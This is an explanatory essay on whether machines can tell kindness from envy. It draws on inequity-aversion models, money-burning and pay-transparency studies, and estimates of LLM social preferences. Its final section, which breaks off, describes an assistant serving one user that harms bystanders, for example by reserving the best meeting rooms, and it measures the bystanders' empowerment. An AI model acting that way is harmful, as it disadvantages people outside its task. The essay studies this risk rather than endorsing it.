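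## Can kindness and envy be told apart from behaviour?

A machine that counts kindness and ignores envy has to work out how much of each a person feels, mostly from that person's choices. Suppose two women are called Alice. The first has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob, and her envy and pride add up to 0.3. By Russell's envy formula, her utility is $1.3\,w_A + 0.2\,w_B$. The second feels no envy or pride and has a caring factor of about 0.154, so her utility is $w_A + 0.154\,w_B$.

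The first utility is 1.3 times the second, so the two women rank all outcomes and all gambles in the same order. Each will give up a unit of her own well-being only if Bob gains more than 6.5 units. But some machines would treat them differently when dividing the 100 units between Alice and an indifferent Bob.

| Who divides the 100 units (shares are Alice / Bob) | Kind and envious Alice | Mildly kind Alice |
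|---|---|---|
| Alice herself, or an assistant loyal to her | 98 / 2 | 98 / 2 |
| A machine that adds up own well-being | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A machine that counts kindness and ignores envy | 31 / 69 | 43 / 57 |
| A machine that counts everything | 54 / 46 | 43 / 57 |

A loyal assistant needs only Alice's choices, and a machine that adds up each person's own well-being doesn't need her feelings about Bob. Filtering out envy requires information about whether Alice is kind or envious, because 12 of Bob's units depend on it. Unless it first rescales everyone's utility, a machine that counts all preferences also needs this information, because envy makes Alice's own well-being matter more to her.

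Observing more choices doesn't help the machine tell the two Alices apart. Suppose it starts by assigning them equal probability. Each choice it observes is equally likely from either Alice, so the probabilities are still equal after a thousand choices. The best it can do is average the two caring factors and give Bob 64 units, which is wrong in both cases. Economists call this an identification problem because more than one set of values fits the data perfectly, however much data there is.

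### Being behind and being ahead

Russell's formula treats envy and pride alike whoever is ahead. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model that separates the two situations. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the amounts of money that Alice and Bob receive, Alice's utility is

$$U_A = x_A - \alpha \max(x_B - x_A,\,0) - \beta \max(x_A - x_B,\,0)$$

Only one of the last two terms applies at a time. When Bob has more, Alice loses $\alpha$ per unit of the gap, which is envy. When she has more, she loses $\beta$ per unit, which economists usually call guilt, even if she has done nothing wrong. A negative $\beta$ means that she enjoys being ahead, which is pride. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike both kinds of gap and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

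Two laboratory games are useful for estimating these numbers. In the ultimatum game, Bob proposes how to split 100 units and Alice accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose he offers her $s$. Accepting leaves her $100 - 2s$ behind him, so she accepts if $s$ is at least $\alpha(100 - 2s)$, or

$$s \ge \frac{100\,\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

A selfish Alice, with $\alpha = 0$, accepts any offer. With $\alpha = 0.5$ she rejects offers below 25, and with $\alpha = 4$, the highest value Fehr and Schmidt assumed, she rejects offers below 44. The smallest offer she accepts therefore gives an estimate of $\alpha$.

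The dictator game gives information about $\beta$ because the dictator, Alice, starts out ahead. Each unit she gives away leaves her with one unit less and narrows the gap by two, so she gives until they are equal if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and keeps everything if it is lower. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review by Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), reports that real gifts do cluster at nothing and at half, but people also give amounts in between.

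An equal split in this game could come from either kindness or guilt, because every unit Alice gives both makes Bob richer and narrows the gap between them. Researchers can separate these two effects by offering choices in which the total payoff varies. For example, if Alice can raise Bob's payoff when he is already ahead, helping him widens the gap.

### One number too many

Varying the payoffs shows how Alice trades her own gains against Bob's in each situation. It still doesn't show why. Put Russell's caring factor $C$ back into the model, with envy $E$ that applies only when Alice is behind and pride $P$ that applies only when she is ahead. Her utility is then

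$$(1+E)\,w_A + (C-E)\,w_B \quad \text{when she is behind}$$

$$(1+P)\,w_A + (C-P)\,w_B \quad \text{when she is ahead}$$

Multiplying $1+C$, $1+E$ and $1+P$ by the same positive number $k$ multiplies the coefficient on $w_A$ by $k$ in both lines. It also multiplies the coefficient on $w_B$ by $k$, because $C - E$ is the difference between $1+C$ and $1+E$, and $C - P$ is the difference between $1+C$ and $1+P$. Alice's whole utility is therefore multiplied by $k$, so she makes the same choices.

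Her choices reveal two exchange rates between her well-being and Bob's, one for each situation, which are too few to determine the model's three unknowns. Fehr and Schmidt got a unique answer by leaving out $C$, but their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only summarise behaviour and don't show how much kindness contributes to it.

### The average person, three ways

The best summary of the estimates is *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which covers 289 estimates from 40 articles. With more weight given to the more precise estimates, the average $\alpha$ is 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average $\beta$ is 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). The average person in these studies dislikes being behind and, somewhat less, being ahead. Someone with these values would reject offers below about 24% of the total in the ultimatum game.

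The three Alices below all behave exactly like that average person. If money and well-being rise together one for one in the experiment, we couldn't tell them apart by any choice they made in it. The last column shows Bob's share of the usual 100 units, with square roots, when the machine dividing them counts kindness and ignores feelings about the gap.

| Caring factor | Envy when behind | Pride when ahead | Bob's share |
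|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | −0.33 (guilt) | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 80 |

The first Alice does not care about Bob for his own sake but is uncomfortable having more than he does. The third cares about him as much as about herself, envies him bitterly when he is ahead, and enjoys being ahead of him. Even if the machine counted the first Alice's guilt as a form of kindness, the result in this example would be the same, because her guilt would be a reason to give Bob units only until the two were equal, and they already are.

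The estimates also vary widely around the average. About 40 percent of the estimates of $\alpha$ were zero or negative, as were about a seventh of the estimates of $\beta$. Among studies that estimated both, the two were almost uncorrelated, so a machine couldn't infer how Alice feels when she is ahead from how she behaves when she is behind.

Estimates of $\alpha$ also depend on the task. Their simple average was 0.63 in strategic games, where people respond to one another, and 0.12 in tasks where one person decides alone. More than half of the estimates from the latter were negative. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the idea that $\alpha$ includes reciprocity in strategic games. Alice may refuse 10 units out of 100 because she feels insulted that Bob offered so little, though she might have accepted the same 10 from a lottery. If a machine inferred "envy" from her rejections and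 then ignored it, it would be ignoring her objection to how Bob treated her.

### Giving for its own sake

People can also give for reasons other than kindness. The economist James Andreoni developed a model around 1990 in which people get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, whatever it does for the recipient. Suppose one Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and gives Bob 20 of her 100 units. A second Alice doesn't care how much Bob has, but she gets pleasure equal to half the square root of her gift, so she also gives 20.

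This time behaviour can separate kindness from warm glow. Suppose a machine moves 10 of Alice's units to Bob before she gives anything. The kind Alice still wants him to have 20, so she adds 10. The Alice with the warm glow has 90 units left and enjoys giving as much as before, so she adds 18, and Bob ends up with 28. Governments run a rough version of this test whenever they raise taxes to fund something people also donate to.

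A machine that takes kindness into account should give an indifferent Bob 69 units in the first case but only 50 in the second, because there Alice would get no warm glow from the machine's gift.

Other gifts seem to come from discomfort at refusing. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which some people gave money when they had to play the dictator game, but avoided the game if they could leave with the full sum. Some paid a dollar to leave. In another experiment, dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could only give, about 70 percent gave something, most often $2.50. When they could also take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20 percent took the dollar.

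No formula based on final payoffs can explain that result, because adding an option that most people reject shouldn't change how they rank the others. People also cooperated at different rates in the same game depending on whether experimenters called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". If a machine estimated Alice's caring factor from any one of these experiments, its estimate would partly reflect how the experiment was set up. Fehr and Charness discuss several possible motives, including people's concern for how they look to others and to themselves, and guilt aversion, which in this literature means not wanting to disappoint someone else's expectations.

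### What Alice expects of Bob

When two people choose at the same time, each one's choice also depends on what they expect the other to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses this for the prisoner's dilemma when each player's utility is their own payoff plus a caring factor times the other player's payoff.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 4, Bob 4 | Alice 0, Bob 5 |
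| Alice defects | Alice 5, Bob 0 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.4. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates. If he defects, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and defecting is worth 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, so she defects. She cooperates whenever she thinks he is more than about 57 percent likely to cooperate.

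Suppose two equally kind Alices differ only in how likely they think Bob is to cooperate. The one who puts the chance at 70 percent cooperates, and the one who puts it at 40 percent doesn't. A machine that assumed they had the same expectations would conclude that the first was kinder. If both players have a factor of 0.4 and know it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, much as with the two students who might or might not study. Hashidate proves that two such equilibria can exist even when players are unsure how much the other cares, if the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. A player who distrusts her own estimate of Bob may also defect, because she will act as if he were less likely to cooperate than she thinks.

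These theoretical results don't show how often beliefs mislead observers in practice. Experimenters can deal with the problem by using the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision, or by asking people what they expect the other player to do.

### Machines that watch people

In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT described a method for self-driving cars to estimate how selfish other drivers are. They gave each driver an angle $\varphi$ and assumed that the driver maximises

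$$\cos\varphi \times \text{own reward} + \sin\varphi \times \text{the other driver's reward}$$

A driver's concern for another driver can be expressed as an angle. A selfish driver has an angle of zero, one who gives both drivers equal weight has an angle of 45 degrees, and a competitive one has a negative angle. The car's software estimates which angles would explain a driver's movements and uses them to predict what the driver will do next. This reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25 percent on recordings of real motorway traffic.

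Both Alices from the start of this section have an angle of about 9 degrees. The car can't tell them apart and doesn't need to, because it only has to predict whether Alice will let it merge. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a machine understands someone's motives well enough to decide which motives should count.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, go further and try to estimate the motives separately. Their model is of an observer who holds a probability for every combination of motives another person might have and updates it after each choice. The link from motives to choices is a formula that allows for mistakes. The probability of choosing option X over option Y is

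$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(X) - U(Y))/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ measures how erratic the person is. If $\tau$ is small, the person nearly always picks the better option, and if it is large, they pick almost at random.

In a first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters choose between divisions of payoffs, then predicted their later choices. One character valued both players' payoffs equally, one was selfish, one wanted the other player to lose, and one wanted itself to lose. The model predicted people's guesses much better than any of over 15,000 alternatives in which observers sort others into a few fixed types. Its total error score was 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best alternative.

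In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing for themselves and predicting one another's choices. A computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, so the choices covered many combinations of kindness and comparison. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 possible utility formulas. The best one had separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead. It also had three exponents that let these effects grow faster or slower than the payoffs.

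On average, choosers put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on the other person's, 0.02 on envy and 0.26 on guilt. About 68 percent of them put more weight on guilt than on envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. A third put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and the researchers conclude that such malice is not rare. They acknowledge that some of the apparent malice may have been strategic, because the students played for course credit and might meet again.

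The identification problem raises a more basic doubt about these figures. If self-interest and altruism are both free to vary, a linear formula can't separate them from envy and guilt. The paper acknowledges this problem for a single comparison term, but says that splitting the term into envy and guilt solves it. Suppose a person's altruism and envy each rise by 0.2, while their self-interest and guilt each fall by 0.2. If they get 3 and the other person gets 5, their utility changes by −0.6 + 1 − 0.4 = 0. If they get 5 and the other person gets 3, it changes by −1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0. The changes cancel for every other pair of payoffs as well.

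The same arithmetic undermines a check on the finding about guilt. The researchers compared two simple linear agents, one with envy of 0.75 and guilt of 0.25 and the other with those values swapped, at many levels of self-interest and altruism. The guilty agent fitted the students better when self-interest was high and altruism low, and the envious agent fitted better when self-interest was low and altruism high. But an envious agent with self-interest of 0.3 and altruism of 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as a guilty agent with self-interest of 0.8 and no altruism, so the check can't show which of them the students resemble.

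The winning formula avoids this exact tie because of its exponents. If kindness grows with Bob's gain along one curve and envy grows with the gap along another, sufficiently varied payoffs can separate them. In simulations with known motives, the researchers recovered altruism well, with a correlation of 0.86 between the true and estimated values, and envy and guilt less well, at 0.71 and 0.60. But they recovered two of the three exponents, for self-interest and for comparison, poorly, at 0.39 and 0.37.

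These simulations also assume that the formula is right. When the researchers allowed a second formula, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better. This formula applies a single exponent to all payoffs and gives separate weights to payoffs above and below 3. In it, the shift between kindness and envy again cancels exactly, as long as both weights on each person's payoff move together. For about half of the students, the better-fitting formula therefore does not determine how kind they are. The experiment supports its conclusions about how people choose more strongly than its conclusions about how many are malicious.

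### Preferences and mistakes

The two Alices can't always be told apart by their mistakes either. The kind and envious Alice has a utility 1.3 times as large, so if both had the same $\tau$, she would make fewer mistakes, and a patient observer could notice. But if her $\tau$ were also 1.3 times as large, both would make the same mistakes equally often. An observer who doesn't know $\tau$ therefore can't tell whether Alice is kind and envious or is mildly kind and a little more careful.

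In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study how to estimate preferences and mistakes together. They tested three language models. Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, with no memory carried over from earlier attempts. The models played three games with a scripted partner: contributing to a public good, contributing enough to avoid a shared loss, and using a common resource that could run out. The researchers told the models what rule the partner would follow, so false expectations about the partner were less of a concern.

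Each model played under 24 instructions about what to care about, and once without any. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the researchers repeated 100 of them ten times to see how consistent the choices were. They estimated how much weight the model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how closely it followed those weights, how far ahead it planned, how much it discounted the future, whether it tended to repeat its choices, and how often it chose at random. A model that contributes little to a public good might not care about its partner, or it might not have thought beyond the current round.

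The estimates broadly matched the instructions. Across the weights, the correlation between the instructed and estimated values ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimated altruism averaged 0.05 for models told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for models told to care only about their partner's. Estimating preferences and mistakes together also predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly.

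When the models were given no instructions, the results depended on the type of test. Besides the games, the researchers used fifteen tests, ten established and five designed for the study, in which a model chooses between outcomes. All three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. An assistant that seems generous in a questionnaire may therefore not act generously when its own payoff is at stake.

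Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making. Their model also has no separate terms for envy and pride, only one number for altruism, which can't be negative, and one for liking or disliking payoff gaps, whoever is ahead. To reproduce the average person in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, it would need an altruism of about −0.07, which it doesn't allow. With that value, it would predict the same choices as Fehr and Schmidt's model, but the person would be classed as slightly hostile and averse to gaps rather than envious and guilty.

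### Evidence from outside the choices

To separate kindness from envy, a machine needs a situation in which one is present and the other isn't. It could ask Alice how she feels about a raise when she knows nothing about Bob's pay, and again when she knows that his pay stayed the same. The raise should feel about 1.3 times as good in the second case if she is both kind and envious, and equally good in both cases if she is only mildly kind. Field studies of income comparison rely on similar self-reports. But Alice may not mean the same thing by "very happy" on two different days, and that could hide a difference of only 30 percent.

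The machine could also hide Bob's results. If Alice knows she will never find out how he did, she has less to envy, but she may still want him to do well. The kind and envious Alice would then give up a unit whenever Bob gained more than two, while the mildly kind Alice would still require him to gain 6.5. This test works only if Alice remains kind when she can't see Bob's results. If she helps Bob because seeing him happy makes her happy, hiding his results removes that motive along with the envy.

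Anonymity removes a different confound, Alice's wish to impress Bob or the experimenter, because neither can tell what she gave. But she may still want to think well of herself. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues describe, people rolled a die under a cup and reported the number, knowing that their payment depended only on that report. Many told the truth even though a lie would have paid more and nobody could have caught them. Anonymous gifts could reflect the same sort of self-respect. Anonymity also doesn't help separate kindness from envy.

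Alice could explain her choices. If she turns down a deal that would help Bob and says she can't bear to see him get ahead again, the machine learns a motive that it couldn't infer from her refusal alone. But people don't always know their own motives, and here Alice also has a reason to hide her envy. She gets 43 units if the machine believes she is only mildly kind, but 31 if she admits the envy. The machine ignores the envy itself, but her admission lets it infer that considerable kindness towards Bob must have been keeping that envy in check.

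## How much people's well-being depends on how others fare

A machine may never find out whether a particular woman is envious, but researchers can estimate how strongly people in general react to a neighbour's earnings or a husband's lost job. The four views lead to very different decisions only if such reactions are large. Suppose Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other, and other people's concern for Bob adds up to 0.02. A machine that counts every preference then gives Bob 51 of the 100 units, and a machine that counts only what people want for their own lives gives him 50. If the concern adds up to 0.5, the first machine gives him 69 units and the second still gives him 50.

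### Richer neighbours

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' self-reported happiness to average earnings where they lived. The World Database of Happiness entry *Luttmer (2005)* lists 8,944 respondents from couples, who rated their lives from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income.

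If the two effects are equal, a rise in everyone's income makes nobody happier. Envy can't produce this result in Russell's formula, because when everyone's own well-being rises by one unit, the gaps between people stay the same and Alice's utility still rises by $1 + C$. Extra income would have to do little for people's own lives unless it put them ahead of others, as could happen if richer neighbours bid up house prices. Alice would then end up with a worse house, which all four views count as a loss, and she might not envy anyone.

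Luttmer's survey covered the same people again years later, which helped rule out the possibility that unhappy people move to richer areas. But neighbours were not randomly assigned, and other researchers have found that richer neighbours bring benefits as well as losses.

### Prizes that not everyone can have

Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people buy expensive things partly to display their rank. In the 1970s Fred Hirsch extended the idea of positional goods to senior jobs and houses in quiet places. Economic growth can't make these goods available to everyone, as it might with cars, because access to them depends on rank and only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth.

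Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good candidates for a job worth 10 units. A machine can coach either of them, which takes that person 2 units of effort. A coached candidate always beats an uncoached one. Otherwise, each has an even chance.

| Who gets coaching | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only Alice | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 |

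Alice gains 3 units by accepting the coaching, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him. If both accept, the machine helps both improve but neither gets any closer to the job, and each ends up with 3 units instead of 5.

Filtering out envy and pride wouldn't change these numbers, because Alice wants the job for its salary and may wish Bob well. A machine would coach nobody whether it added up people's own well-being or their whole utilities. But few goods are purely positional. If the coaching also taught each of them something worth 3 units, both would end up with 6 units and the machine should offer the coaching.

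The owner's pride in Veblen's luxuries and other people's envy may cancel out, as they did in Russell's formula, leaving only the cost of buying them. If Bob never sees Alice's expensive watch, he loses nothing, but she may not enjoy it much.

### Showing people what others earn

In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, launched a website where anyone could look up a state employee's pay. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. The email changed what people knew about pay without changing anyone's pay. A few days later, the researchers surveyed all the staff.

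Among the 6,411 employees in the main analysis, the email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to almost 50 percent. Among those who earned less than the median in their department and type of job, it lowered an index of satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation and raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. It did not make those who earned more than the median more satisfied. The effect was concentrated among the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and people's rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

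These averages include people who ignored the email. If the email affected only the 28 percent who visited the site because of it, the effect on them was about 3.6 times as large.

The low-paid staff were unhappy to learn that their colleagues earned more, which supports the idea that people compare themselves with others. Employees who didn't care about rank might have welcomed the news as a sign of raises to come. But the index partly reflects beliefs about fairness. One of its three questions asked whether employees thought their pay was fair compared with their colleagues' pay, and a woman who discovers that she earns less for the same work could change her answer without envying anyone. Also, only about one in five employees answered the survey.

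The lack of any gain among the better paid does not fit well with Russell's envy formula, in which one person's pleasure at being ahead can offset another's pain at being behind. Suppose instead that nobody takes pleasure in being ahead, and that envy reduces the utility of the person behind by half the gap in well-being. If Alice's own well-being is 8 and Bob's is 6, envy takes 1 unit from Bob, so their utilities add up to 13. If each had 6.6, the sum would be 13.2. A machine that counted this kind of envy would therefore choose the equal division, even though it lowers the total of their own well-being from 14 to 13.2.

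Norway's tax records went online in 2001, which allowed a similar test across a whole country. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. These increases are large, but they don't show that total happiness fell, since the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

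Other people's good fortune doesn't always hurt. Card and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn and others in which people were no less happy after their neighbours won the lottery.

### Should a machine hide the gap?

If envy depends on what people can see, a machine could reduce it without redistributing money. An assistant that chooses which news to show Alice could leave out her colleague's new kitchen. It could also tell her the usual salary for her job without naming anyone. That might spare her the most painful comparisons, since at one campus, 87 percent of those who visited the pay website because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department.

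According to an American Economic Association article on Perez-Truglia's research, people in Norway have been able to find out since 2014 who searched for their tax records, which might discourage snooping on friends. This remedy is milder than making the records secret. Perez-Truglia thinks governments should look for forms of disclosure that keep the benefits of openness and do less harm.

Hiding an inequality doesn't remove it. If Bob does the same work as Alice for half the pay, he may be content as long as he doesn't know, but he is still underpaid. Card and colleagues point out that employers have an incentive to stop employees from discussing their pay, because the low-paid lose more satisfaction from pay being open than the high-paid gain. When they wrote, about a third of American companies forbade such discussion.

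The distress can also be useful. The low-paid staff in California were more likely to say they would look for another job, and some may have found a better one. Suppose learning Alice's pay lowers Bob's contentment by 1 unit but gives him a 30 percent chance of a raise worth 5 units. On average he gains half a unit by knowing, but a machine designed only to keep him satisfied this week would not tell him.

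It seems reasonable for an assistant to stop volunteering pointless comparisons, but not to hide Alice's pay from Bob when he asks about it. Many people seem to want to know what their colleagues earn, since hundreds of staff chose to look it up on the website after a single email.

### Paying to make others poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people who feel envy would act on it. In the main experiment, 116 people played in anonymous groups of four. They first won or lost money by betting, and two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Each player could then pay to "burn" the others' money. Destroying a pound cost between 2 and 25 pence, depending on the session.

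In total, 62.5 percent of the players burned someone's money, even though the researchers had expected the highest price to stop most burning. The average player lost almost half of their earnings. The amount burned didn't fall noticeably as the price rose from 2 to 10 pence. If money and well-being rise together one for one, a player who pays 10 pence to destroy a pound has a caring factor of −0.1 or lower.

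Most players burned at least as much of the richest person's money as of anyone else's. Poorer players also treated money the rich had won by betting differently from money they had been given. The richer players seem to have expected others to burn their money and retaliated in advance, so their burning may be weak evidence of what they wanted for the others.

Zizzo's follow-up experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, weakened this motive by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so a player's choice took effect only when nobody else's did. Almost half of the players still burned money, and together they destroyed about 23 percent of what the others had earned.

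In *The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009), two players could each destroy the other's money for free, with no inequality to correct. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reports that players did so in 8.5 percent of decisions when the victim would know who was responsible, and in nearly 40 percent when a random draw might also destroy the money, so that the victim could not be sure a player had done it.

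In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with about 24,000 participants and found that people reduced someone else's earnings in about 30 percent of the cases where they could. This was less common when people had got their money by a fair process.

When people in experiments "burn" (destroy) each other's money, most of it may be retaliation rather than malice. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, asked 300 Czech and Slovak students whether they would burn a partner's money in three situations: after the partner had burned theirs, after the partner had chosen not to, and when the partner was richer but had no way to affect them. A spiteful person would burn the money in all three. Someone who dislikes being behind would burn it after an attack or when the partner was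 richer, while someone who only retaliates would leave the richer partner alone.

About 45 percent of the students never burned anything, and another 45 percent only retaliated. Six percent acted because they disliked inequality, and 1.7 percent were spiteful. Burning was free, so even faint spite should have led students to burn. The experiment also failed to reproduce the effect of an alibi, although it was large enough to have a 93 percent chance of detecting it.

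Jeon and Mago review other experiments in which only one player could attack and so had nothing to fear from the other. Between zero and 15.5 percent of these players attacked, depending on the experiment. In one of the experiments, nobody attacked when only one player could, but 78 percent of games ended in an attack when both could.

Unprovoked malice towards strangers therefore seems uncommon, but it could still affect the decisions of a machine that adds up everyone's preferences. In a town of 10,000, 1.7 percent is 170 people. If each had a caring factor of −0.012 towards Bob, together they would lower the weight the machine gives his well-being from 1 to about −1. The 4,500 people who never burn could more than offset this if each had a factor of just 0.0005. Whether the machine protects Bob would depend on feelings too weak for any of these experiments to measure.

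Anonymous strangers also have little reason to hate each other. In an American experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, destruction rose among both Democrats and Republicans when players learned which party their partner supported. Experiments with anonymous strangers reveal even less about feuding neighbours or couples in a bitter divorce.

### When a partner loses a job

The best evidence on kindness comes from families. In *Your spouse is fired! How much do you care?*, Nikolova and Ayhan studied German couples between 1991 and 2015 in which one partner lost a job because their workplace closed. Closures are useful here because problems at home are unlikely to cause them. The other partner's life satisfaction fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the partner who lost the job. Wives' life satisfaction had not recovered two years later.

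Dividing the partner's loss by the unemployed person's loss gives a caring factor of about 0.25 to 0.33. This calculation works whether or not people care about each other's whole utility, because feedback multiplies both losses by the same number. Suppose Bob has a partner who cares about him this much and nobody cares about Carol. If a machine counted the partner's feelings when dividing the 100 units between Bob and Carol, it would give Bob 61 to 64 of them.

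Nikolova and Ayhan also report that lost income did not cause the drop. They explain in Brookings' *How much will your spouse suffer if you become unemployed* that unemployment hurts people mainly because they lose social contacts and part of their identity. Replacing the lost wages would therefore undo only part of the damage to either partner.

Some of the partner's loss may have nothing to do with sympathy, since living with someone who is anxious and at home all day can be hard even for a selfish person. Illness is a clearer example. *Health consequences of spousal health shocks*, which compared matched American couples, found that depressive symptoms and difficulties with everyday activities both rose slightly among people whose partner had received a new diagnosis. Worry might explain the rise in depressive symptoms, but caring for a sick partner is also exhausting. That exhaustion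 affects the carer's own well-being, so even Dworkin, who would leave out concern for others, should count it.

Relatives other than partners may be less affected. *Measuring Health Spillovers for Economic Evaluation* compares survivors of meningitis with 901 of their family members. A relative's health score was 0.16 points lower for each point by which the survivor's was lower. This is only an association, and relatives may share genes or a way of life that affects the health of both.

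Factors of this size can change the outcome of real cases. Under Ng's rule, Carol has to pay 120 units for a safety measure worth 100 to Bob if the factors for the people close to him add up to more than 0.2. A partner with a factor of 0.25 brings the net benefit to +5, so she has to pay. A single relative with a factor of 0.16 leaves it at −4, so she doesn't, but two such relatives bring it to +12, so she does. Whether Carol has to pay therefore depends on how many people would be upset if Bob got hurt, and on estimates too imprecise to show whether their factors add up to more than 0.2.

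### What people feel and what they would choose

The studies of neighbours, colleagues and couples measure how people say they feel, while the burning experiments measure what people do, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose each unit of Bob's well-being lowers Alice's happiness by 0.3 units because she is jealous, but she is ashamed of this and wouldn't give up anything to make him worse off. A machine that adds up happiness gives her 67 units, while one that adds up the preferences people reveal in their choices gives her 50.

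On Ng's view, reported feelings are the right evidence. The evidence from German couples supports his belief that people's feelings about others are strong, but he would also have to count the Californian staff's unhappiness about their colleagues' pay.

Anyone who wants to count every preference needs to know what people would give up to satisfy them. A drop in satisfaction of a tenth of a standard deviation doesn't show that an employee would pay a dollar to cut a colleague's salary. The money-burning experiments do measure what people will pay to make others worse off. But Staněk and colleagues cast doubt on whether those payments reflect a lasting wish to harm someone, since a student who burns a partner's money only after an attack doesn't want to harm a peaceful partner.

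If few people are spiteful, Harsanyi's filter will seldom overrule anyone by ignoring spite. Envy is a bigger problem for the filter, because the pay studies suggest that it is common, but they can't cleanly separate it from a justified complaint about pay.

A machine that counts only what people want for their own lives can ignore most of these findings, but it still has to account for cases where someone else's misfortune makes a person's own life harder, such as when caring for someone exhausts the carer. A loyal assistant can't reliably judge how much Alice would give up for Bob from findings about the average German husband.

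### Concern that shifts with happiness

These estimates say little about how people's concern for one another changes. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2026), in *The pursuit of happiness*, offer a theory of this, which they illustrate with simple games but do not test on data. In the case of two people, Alice's happiness is

$$u_A = (1 - q)\,\pi_A + p\,u_B + h_A$$

Here $\pi_A$ is Alice's material payoff, $p$ is the weight she puts on Bob's happiness, and $h_A$ covers circumstances such as health and security. Caring about Bob reduces her enjoyment of her own payoff by a fraction $q$, which grows as $p$ moves away from zero in either direction. Over time, Alice adjusts $p$ in whatever direction makes her happier.

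For example, if the cost is $q = p^2$ and Bob doesn't care about Alice, her best weight is $p = u_B/(2\pi_A)$. When Alice's payoff is 10 and Bob's happiness is 4, the weight is 0.2. If his happiness rises to 8, the weight doubles to 0.4, because sharing in his happiness is more rewarding. The weight falls to 0.1 if her own payoff doubles instead. People in the general model also tend to care more about those who are happier than they are, and the rich tend to be selfish.

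In the model, spite appears only when the other person's happiness is below zero. If Bob's happiness is −4, Alice's best weight on his happiness is −0.2, since caring about him would make her less happy and disliking him lets her enjoy his misery. The model therefore directs hostility at the people who are worst off. Zizzo and Oswald's players instead mostly burned the richest person's money. This doesn't refute the model, because money isn't happiness, but the model leaves out the pain of having less than others, which the pay studies suggest is real.

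If Princepe and colleagues are right, a machine can't measure Alice's caring factor once and keep using it, because helping Bob would change it. A machine that counted every preference would also tend to favour people who are already happy and neglect the most miserable. Filtering out hostility would stop it from penalising the miserable for being disliked, but it would still tend to favour the happy because they attract more kindness.

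## What happens to other people when an AI serves one person

A manager's AI assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, and her staff struggle to find anywhere to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a risk that doesn't depend on malice or envy. An assistant that works only for its user has no incentive to avoid harming other people.

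### How much Bob can still do

Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss by his empowerment, which is how far his actions influence what happens next. If $A$ stands for Bob's actions over the next few steps and $S$ for the situation afterwards, his empowerment is

$$E_B = I(A; S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing his actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the later situation. Suppose Bob is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step takes him to a different square. His empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, so that he stays put when he tries either, it falls to 1.5 bits. If an assistant freezes him, all four attempts end the same way and his empowerment is zero.

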